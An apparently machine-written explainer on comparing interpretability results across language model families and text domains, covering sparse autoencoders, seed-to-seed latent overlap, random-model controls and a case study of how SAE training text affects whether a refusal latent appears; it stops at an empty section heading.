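# How learned features and attention patterns differ across model families and text domains, and what that means for comparing interpretability results

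## What is being compared: features, attention heads and the sources of difference

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks to explain how they produce their behaviour. Most of this research concerns large language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Researchers describe a model's internals mainly in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, and attention heads, which are the components that move information from one token to another.

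A description of this kind usually comes from one model and one body of text. Other models may differ inside, especially those from another model family. A family is a group of models from one developer that share a design, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and most of their training data. Examples are Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, Qwen from Alibaba and Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI. Even in a single model, web pages, chat transcripts and medical notes activate different features. Researchers have to test how far a finding holds beyond the model and text it came from, and to do that they need a clear idea of what they are comparing.

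### Activations, the residual stream and attention heads

When a language model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to one running list of numbers per token, called the residual stream. The size of this list varies widely between models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) studies models including Pythia-70m, with 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers.

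Each layer has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that transforms each token's numbers separately. In the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer ℓ updates the residual stream h in two steps:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Both steps are additions, so the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore study one component's contribution in isolation, or remove it to see what depends on it (ablation).

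An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. From each token's vector, a head computes three shorter ones, the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights in A are the head's attention pattern. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the residual stream. In an induction head, a type found in many models, the pattern depends on repeated text. If a text contains "the cat sat" and later "the cat", at the second "cat" the head gives most weight to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and this makes "sat" a likelier prediction.

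Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its index, as in layer 3, head 1, but the index has no meaning across models. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that even when two models have the same design and training data, there is no intrinsic reason for the same function to develop at the same index. Anyone comparing heads across models therefore has to match them by something else, such as their attention patterns or the effect of ablating them.

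### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the single units in the hidden layer of an MLP, are an obvious but imperfect choice for studying features because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. For example, a well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. But if only a few features are active at once, a model can store many more than 512 of them along directions that are nearly at right angles, with slight interference between them. Each neuron then contributes to many features.

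Researchers now dispute how bad the problem is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the cat-and-car neuron simply detects pointed, V-shaped contours. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his preliminary estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the extraction tools meant to replace them.

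These results concern MLP neurons, but many comparisons between models use the residual stream. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets individual neurons apart from other directions in the activation space. No such function singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a feature there can lie along any direction, and researchers need a tool to find it.

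### Sparse autoencoders

The most common such tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of many. In the form that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to Pythia models, it takes an activation vector h and computes

z = ReLU(W h + b) (the encoder)

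ĥ = D z (the decoder)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is the sparse code, and its entries are the latents. Each column of D is the direction for one latent, and together the latents form the dictionary. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, weighted by λ.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, and an SAE trained on them has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two codes rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly. One sets the first latent to 3, the second to 4 and the third to zero. The other sets the third latent to 5 and the others to zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first code and 0.5 for the second, so training pushes the SAE towards the second code, which has only one active latent. If the model uses (0.6, 0.8) as a feature, that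 latent matches it.

Researchers usually judge an SAE by two scores. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared reconstruction error to the activations' total squared distance from their mean. Suppose the toy SAE processes four tokens.

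| Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | third at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | first at 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 0) | first at 2 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 4) | first at 1, second at 3 | (1, 3) | 1 |

The four tokens have five active latents in total, so L0 is 1.25. The mean activation is (2, 2), and each token lies at a squared distance of 5 from it, for a total of 20. The errors add up to 2, so the explained variance is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. The reconstructions in the last two rows are too small, a typical side effect of penalizing the size of the latents. The TopK SAE, a popular variant, avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each token. With k = 32, a common choice, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents, about one latent in a thousand is active for each token.

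There is a trade-off between the two scores, because a code with more active latents can reconstruct more. Neither score measures what a latent represents. To find out, researchers examine the texts on which the latent is most active and write a label, or have a language model do so. The label is a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by ablating the latent or by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that was active on apostrophes, the model's prediction of a following "s" dropped more than its prediction of any other token.

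### What a dictionary contains

The feature distribution of a dictionary is the set of concepts its latents represent, the proportions in which it covers them, and how often each latent is active. Two dictionaries can differ in all of these, most clearly when one has a concept that the other lacks.

Dictionaries can also divide the same concept more or less finely. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues studied was active on only some apostrophes. Other latents in the same dictionary covered those in "I'll" and "they'll", and those in "don't" and "won't". A smaller dictionary might have one latent for all of them, so a search for one-to-one matches would leave some latents unmatched even though both dictionaries cover apostrophes. Finer latents can also cause feature absorption, in which they activate in place of a general latent on some inputs where the general latent should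 be active.

How often a latent is active depends on the text as well as on the dictionary. A latent for polite apologies may be active on one token in a hundred in customer-service chat and almost never in source code. A reported frequency is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also says what text it was measured on.

### The universality hypothesis

Comparing dictionaries and heads across models tests the universality hypothesis, the idea that models trained independently on similar tasks develop similar internals. In its strong form, models converge on the same features, so a catalogue of features from one model would largely work for another. Barez and colleagues take the weak form to mean that models share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but encode them differently. Lan and colleagues propose a geometric version, in which two models' individual features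 differ but are arranged similarly, so that a rotation could bring one set close to the other. For example, the months of the year lie in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. In that case, a finding might still transfer, but only after a translation between the two models' feature spaces.

The evidence is better for the weak form than for the strong form. Induction heads and other patterns recur in many models, whereas the case for the strong form rests largely on similarity measures that, according to Barez and colleagues, have proved fragile. Among GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts across models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which cites this figure, adds that polysemantic neurons may obscure features that the models share, and that studies using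 SAEs found much more similarity.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that differences between networks follow systematically from their architecture, training data and objectives, so we should expect partial overlap. They reject the idea of a single end point, including the strong view that whatever two good models do not share is noise or error. Much of their evidence comes from animals, human perception and vision models, so it makes their hypothesis plausible for language models but does not settle it.

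Interpretability research has also concentrated on few model families. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. *MIB* notes that GPT-2 Small, unlike Qwen 2.5, had been studied extensively, and that a model as small as GPT-2 Small may rely on different mechanisms from larger ones. More SAEs have since become available. By 2026 Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, listed them for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3, among others. But a comparison needs more than dictionaries, and as Trott observes, nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

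### A missing refusal latent, and five ways to explain it

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on one model and finds a latent that is active when the model refuses a harmful request. Steering with it makes the model refuse harmless requests too, so "refusal" seems like the right label for it. The researcher then trains an SAE on a model from another family and finds no such latent. This result has at least five possible explanations, so it doesn't by itself show that the two models handle refusal differently.

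1. The model's design. The second model may have more layers, a wider residual stream or a different kind of attention, and may represent refusal at a layer the SAE did not cover, or along several directions together. Barez and colleagues warn that even a direction which successfully steers refusal need not capture all of how a model represents it.
2. The model's own training data. Its developer may have trained it on few examples of refusals or none, in which case there may be no refusal feature to find.
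3. The SAE training text, meaning the text the researcher runs through the finished model to train the SAE. If it consists of web pages, refusals are rare in it, and the SAE lowers its loss more by using its latents for commoner things. The model then has the feature and the dictionary lacks it.
4. The evaluation text or prompts. The latent may exist but stay silent, or carry a misleading label, because the researcher looked for it with the wrong text. On Neuronpedia, the page for one latent of Qwen3-32B, labelled "clamping", draws its examples from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a large general text collection. A latent specific to refusals in chat could easily look meaningless there.
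5. The seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds learn partly different latents, so the second SAE may have missed refusal by chance. The model's own training had a seed as well.

The list builds on Trott, who defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and mentions prompts as a possible further dimension. An SAE adds two more sources of difference, its own training text and its own seed.

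The models themselves differ in design and training data. The SAE's training text, its seed and the evaluation text are part of the measurement, and changing any of them could make the latent disappear even if the researcher studied the same model twice. Someone who believes in strong universality would suspect the measurement first, while someone who agrees with Bosch and colleagues would not be surprised by a real difference, and the missing latent alone isn't enough to tell which view is right.

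Ready-made dictionaries make the problem worse because they often differ in their settings too. When Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, the public SAE for Llama 3 had 65,536 latents and the one for Llama 3.1 had 32,768, and the two enforced sparsity by different methods. Researchers can avoid some of this by training their own SAEs with matched settings and text, or by training one dictionary on both models at once (a crosscoder). The SAE's seed is the easiest of the five sources to check, since it takes only a second training run on the same activations.

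## Two controls: retraining the same SAE, and using an untrained model

Before comparing two models, a researcher needs to know how much two SAEs differ when they are trained on the same model and text. Retraining the same SAE with another seed measures this. The second control replaces the trained model with one that has random weights. That model has learned nothing, so whatever an SAE finds in it must come from the text, the model's design or the SAE itself.

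### Matching the latents of two SAEs

As with attention heads, a latent's index means nothing in another SAE, so a comparison has to start by pairing the latents up.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have two latents each, with these cosines:

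| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching each latent in A to its nearest neighbour would pair both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.80 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm twice, once on the latents' encoder directions (the rows of W) and once on their decoder directions (the columns of D). They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. A cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees, is far above chance in a space of 512 dimensions, where two random directions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.035.

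### How many latents two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared about 30%.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as the SAEs grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs overlapped less than ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. These differences may help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, found more than 90% overlap.

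Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, turned overlap into a score for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents:

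| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold per latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs are more stable partly, but not only, because they reconstruct less well. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents reconstructs almost as well as the TopK SAE with 32, yet has a larger share of stable latents.

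The ranking of SAE types is not settled, however. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that researchers should prioritize consistency, found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones on Pythia-160M. For each type, they chose the settings that gave the most consistent results across three runs. Their TopK SAEs reached an average matched cosine of 0.80, which is not comparable with the 42% figure because it measures something different. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38.

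Even for one layer of one model, the baseline can vary widely with the training recipe. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in an SAE trained with another seed, and fewer than 2% passed a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the same layer, and 64% of the latents had a decoder match in each of the SAEs trained with two other seeds.

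Jedryszek and Crook raised their strict figure to about 35% of live latents by penalizing large weights in the SAE. The penalty also left most latents dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still live in one setting. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

The baseline also depends on the model. With dictionaries of 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 34–48% of latents were stable in GPT-2, 42–51% in Pythia-160M and 56–68% in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer. So a researcher comparing two of these models needs to measure a baseline for each rather than use one from someone else's paper.

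### What the unshared latents represent

Paulo and Belrose found that many of the unshared latents are interpretable, so researchers can't discard them all as noise. They had a language model write an explanation for each latent, then tested how well the explanation could be used to tell passages where the latent was active from passages where it wasn't. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also scored very well.

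In one SAE, for example, a latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE could easily have concluded that the model had no feature for such citations.

On average, though, the latents that vary with the seed have less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable latents separately, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Many unstable latents concern spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

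Rare latents are also harder to reproduce, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare but important feature such as refusal. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the rarest latents had an average matched cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic explanation. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and an SAE with a limited number of latents recovers the most common ones first. A larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

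If this also holds for the activations inside language models, large SAEs could have low overlap and still share a core of frequent features. However, the experiment varied the size of the SAE and did not measure how many of the rare features would reappear with a different seed.

### Whether more training data makes latents reproducible

More data clearly helps, and a dictionary may need far more of it to become reproducible than to reconstruct well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the strict definition of a shared latent. These are their results for Gemma 2 2B:

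| Training tokens | BatchTopK: shared with reference | ReLU: shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but most latents still had no close match. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that someone else would find the same latents.

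These figures may even overstate how much SAEs trained from different seeds would share. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely with independent seeds, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, also used the same seed, which could make latents from different layers easier to match.

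More data doesn't entirely remove the problem either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Predicting which latents will reappear

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They calculated six statistics for each latent: how often it is active, how strongly it activates, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and "neighbour crowding", the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the ten nearest ones in the same dictionary.

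They then trained a simple classifier to separate stable latents, which matched in both other seeds, from unstable ones, which matched in neither. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, which is 0.5 by chance. On Pythia-70M, frequency alone scored 0.610, crowding alone 0.816, and all six statistics together 0.869.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite of the crowding result. They thought every SAE should easily find an isolated direction, while a crowded region should leave many ways to place the latents. Because a latent in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching an unrelated neighbour, they also compared when the latents were active. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, and the next-best matches had almost none, so the matches seem to be real.

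The classifier also worked on a second model family, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics it uses. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414 on GPT-2 small, worse than chance. One statistic, the effect on reconstruction, varied 142 times as widely in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M and outweighed the others. Rescaling each statistic to GPT-2's own average and spread raised the score to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2 itself. The rescaling needs no extra seeds, so a researcher with one SAE for a new model could roughly estimate which latents to trust.

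They trained all their SAEs on the data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose did the same, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. SAEs that different teams train independently may well agree less.

### Different latents in a similar subspace

Two dictionaries can have different latents and still cover much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a crowded plane can be divided up in many ways and each SAE divided it differently. The plane itself still matched across SAEs much better than chance.

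Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents concentrate in a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones occupy. The region found with one seed also fits the unstable latents from other seeds. The same idea motivates comparisons of whole feature spaces between models, like those of Lan and colleagues.

This is good evidence that the unstable latents are not pure noise. But the shared region has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so agreement on it is much weaker than agreement on particular features. It is also little help to a researcher who wants to label a single latent or steer with it, since an SAE trained from another seed would divide the region differently.

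### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the second control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on several untrained versions. One version had the weights from before training, and two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. One of these two replaced every weight, and the other kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

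To score the SAEs, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens on which the latent was active had been marked correctly. With noise as input, the scores were near chance. SAEs from the trained and untrained models had similar scores, especially at the larger model sizes.

An untrained model still represents each token with its own vector, so information about which word is present passes through the layers. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with simple algebra. If an activation is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same features active, even if W is random. An SAE can then find latents for individual words, which are very easy to explain.

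One of their untrained models had a latent that activated on the word "papers". The automatic explanation mentioned academic papers and court documents, but the passages that activated the latent most also included abrasive papers and the papers for a vehicle. The latent tracked the word and had no apparent connection to any one meaning.

The SAEs did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, and some latents were active on many different tokens yet still had accurate explanations. In the untrained models, latents mostly remained active on only one or a few tokens. Training the model therefore changes the SAE's dictionary in a way that the average interpretability score does not measure.

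*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness by comparing trained SAEs with random baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and came just as close on two other standard tests.

Retraining an SAE with a different seed separates trained from untrained models better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the explanations could still score well, but the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply. Most recurring latents therefore seem to depend on something the model has learned, though some may not. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, both seeds produced a latent for percent signs, and a latent that simple could reflect the text alone.

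### Applying the controls to two models

Suppose the Llama 3 8B dictionary and one from Qwen share 30% of their latents. Two SAEs on Llama itself also share about 30%, so this result is not evidence that the models differ. About 92,000 of the 131,072 latents have no close counterpart even in a second SAE on the same model, so their absence from the Qwen dictionary doesn't show that Qwen lacks those features. An overlap of 10% could be evidence of a difference, provided that two SAEs on Qwen also share about 30%.

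Researchers must measure both overlaps in the same way. Different models have different activation spaces, so the cosine between a Llama direction and a Qwen direction means nothing by itself. Researchers can instead match latents that are active on the same tokens, but then they must match the latents of the retrained SAEs the same way.

The baseline also affects what we can infer from a single missing latent. Suppose the researcher looking for the refusal latent from the first section starts with even odds that the second model has no refusal feature. The latent will certainly be missing if the model lacks the feature, but it will also be missing 70% of the time if the model has the feature and an SAE finds it only 30% of the time. Its absence therefore raises the probability that the model lacks the feature from 50% to only 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59%. For a latent that reappears in 95% of runs,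 the same calculation gives 1/(1 + 0.05), or 95%. Both figures assume that an SAE on the second model would find a shared feature as reliably as a retrained SAE on the first, which is probably optimistic.

Seed differences make models look less alike than they are, but latents for individual words can make them look more alike. Any two models that process English text will distinguish "papers" from other words, whatever else they have learned. If most of the matched latents represent individual words, even a high overlap is weak evidence that the models work in the same way. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with a randomized copy of one model and seeing how much of the overlap remains.

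## Web text, chat and medicine: one model, different SAE training text

Both controls in the previous section kept the SAE training text fixed. Changing that text while keeping the model the same shows how much of an SAE's dictionary depends on the text it was trained on. The choice of text should matter most for concepts, such as refusals, that are common in one kind of text and rare in another.

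### Why frequency decides which concepts get a latent

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training lowers its average loss over all tokens. A latent for a rare concept can reduce that average only slightly, however well it works when the concept is present.

Suppose two SAEs are trained on the same model's activations, one on web text and one on chat. Without a latent for a certain concept, each SAE has 4 extra units of squared error at every token where the concept is present. In web text the concept occurs at one token in 100,000, so a latent for it would save 4/100,000 = 0.00004 units per token. In chat it occurs at one token in 500, so the latent would save 4/500 = 0.008. If the least useful latent in each dictionary saves 0.001, the SAE trained on chat learns the concept. The SAE trained on web text doesn't, because the new latent would replace one that saves 25 times as much.

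With these numbers, a concept must occur at least once in 4,000 tokens to get a latent, but it can be rarer if the error is larger. If a latent reduced the error by 400 units each time the concept occurred, instead of 4, it would save 0.004 per token even in web text, which is enough for the concept to get a latent.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a formal version of this argument. They treat SAE training as the problem of dividing N latents among the model's features so as to minimize

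expected loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of SAE latents for it, and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. In the simplest case, the loss on a present feature is 1 if it has no latent and λ, the sparsity penalty, if it has one. A latent for feature i then lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most frequent features.

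The derivation assumes that each latent represents only one feature and that different features are at right angles, but Michaud and colleagues accept that real SAEs break both assumptions. They also describe a complication that could leave fewer latents for rare concepts. Some features vary along a curve, as the months of the year do along a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the curve with more latents, each for a shorter stretch. In a simulation where the most common feature behaved like this, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It is unclear whether this happens in real models, since some of their artificial curves and surfaces took up very few latents.

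Measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, fit the basic argument. Researchers checked three dictionaries for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary with 32,768 live latents would have a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs once in about 33,000 tokens. Even the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all.

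A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, if a dictionary has one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together can pick out New York City, but someone searching for a New York City latent would not find one.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations with known features, uses the same kind of skewed feature frequencies by default. The paper notes that very rare features are hard for an SAE to learn and that very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

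The Claude measurements can't show why a latent is missing. The SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The SAE's text may have contained too few examples of the concept, or Sonnet may never have learned it well. To separate these explanations, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the SAE's training text.

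### Refusal in Qwen: web text against chat

In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chat models. All other settings were identical. The researchers wrapped each Pile passage in Qwen's chat format, as if a user had typed it, so that both SAEs saw the format during training.

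They then evaluated each SAE on both kinds of text:

| SAE training text | Evaluation text | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Added prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

The last column shows how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. On each kind of text, the SAE trained on that kind explained about 6 percentage points more variance than the other SAE and used fewer active latents. Each row is an average over only 20 passages, so small differences mean little.

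By these scores, the Pile SAE is slightly worse than the chat SAE for chat, but it is far worse for refusal. The researchers calculated a "refusal direction" by taking the model's average activation at the end of harmful requests and subtracting the average at the end of harmless ones. A good dictionary should be able to reconstruct this direction. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how differently they activated on the two kinds of request, then looked for the combination of the top k latents' directions that came closest to the refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate it better than the chat SAE did with one.

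The top latent in the chat SAE was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The top latent in the Pile SAE was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent whose direction was closest to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent any mention of harm. The frequency argument predicts this, because web pages often mention harm but rarely contain a harmful request to an assistant. These labels are tentative because they come from a brief look at the passages that activated each latent most.

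An SAE trained on only the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on four times as much text. The amount of training text therefore doesn't explain the result.

They then trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B from before chat training, using the same two sets of text. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this concept, the SAE's training text mattered more than whether it was trained on the base or chat model.

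This is strong evidence that one model can seem to have or lack a refusal latent depending on the SAE's training text. However, it comes from one small model, one type of SAE and one concept. The researchers also trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed. A lucky seed on the chat side is an unlikely explanation, because three SAEs trained on chat text did better than the chat model's Pile SAE, but that Pile SAE could have been an unlucky run. A much larger dictionary trained on the Pile might also have included a refusal latent.

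### Comparing the effect of text with the effect of the seed

A set of 73 SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small allows a more direct comparison of the effects of seed and training text. SAEs that differed only in their seed shared 55–85% of their latents. The overlap was lower when one SAE was trained on OpenWebText, which contains web pages, and the other on TinyStories, which contains synthetic short stories. These percentages are probably too high because the matching method let several latents share a partner, but this should affect both comparisons.

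The text also influences how much the seed matters. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed, using 100 million tokens of text for most models. They counted one-to-one matches with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. These are their results for two Pythia models:

| SAE training text | Pythia 1.4B: shared latents | Pythia 2.8B: shared latents |
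|---|---|---|
| Text the model generated itself | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61% | 13% |

Pythia models were not instruction-tuned, so instruction datasets are unlike most of their training text. Cho and colleagues conclude that training dictionaries on unfamiliar text makes them less reproducible. The evidence is mixed, since two of the three instruction datasets made almost no difference in the smaller model. Text generated by the model itself does not seem to be the best choice either. In each of five other models, at least one of two web collections gave slightly more reproducible latents than the model's own text.

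In Pythia 2.8B, 87% of the latents an SAE learned from FLAN, an instruction dataset, had no match in a second SAE trained on FLAN. A researcher who compares SAEs trained on web text and on instruction data therefore needs to measure, for each kind of text, how many latents match between SAEs that differ only in their random seed.

### Using a base model's SAE on a chat model

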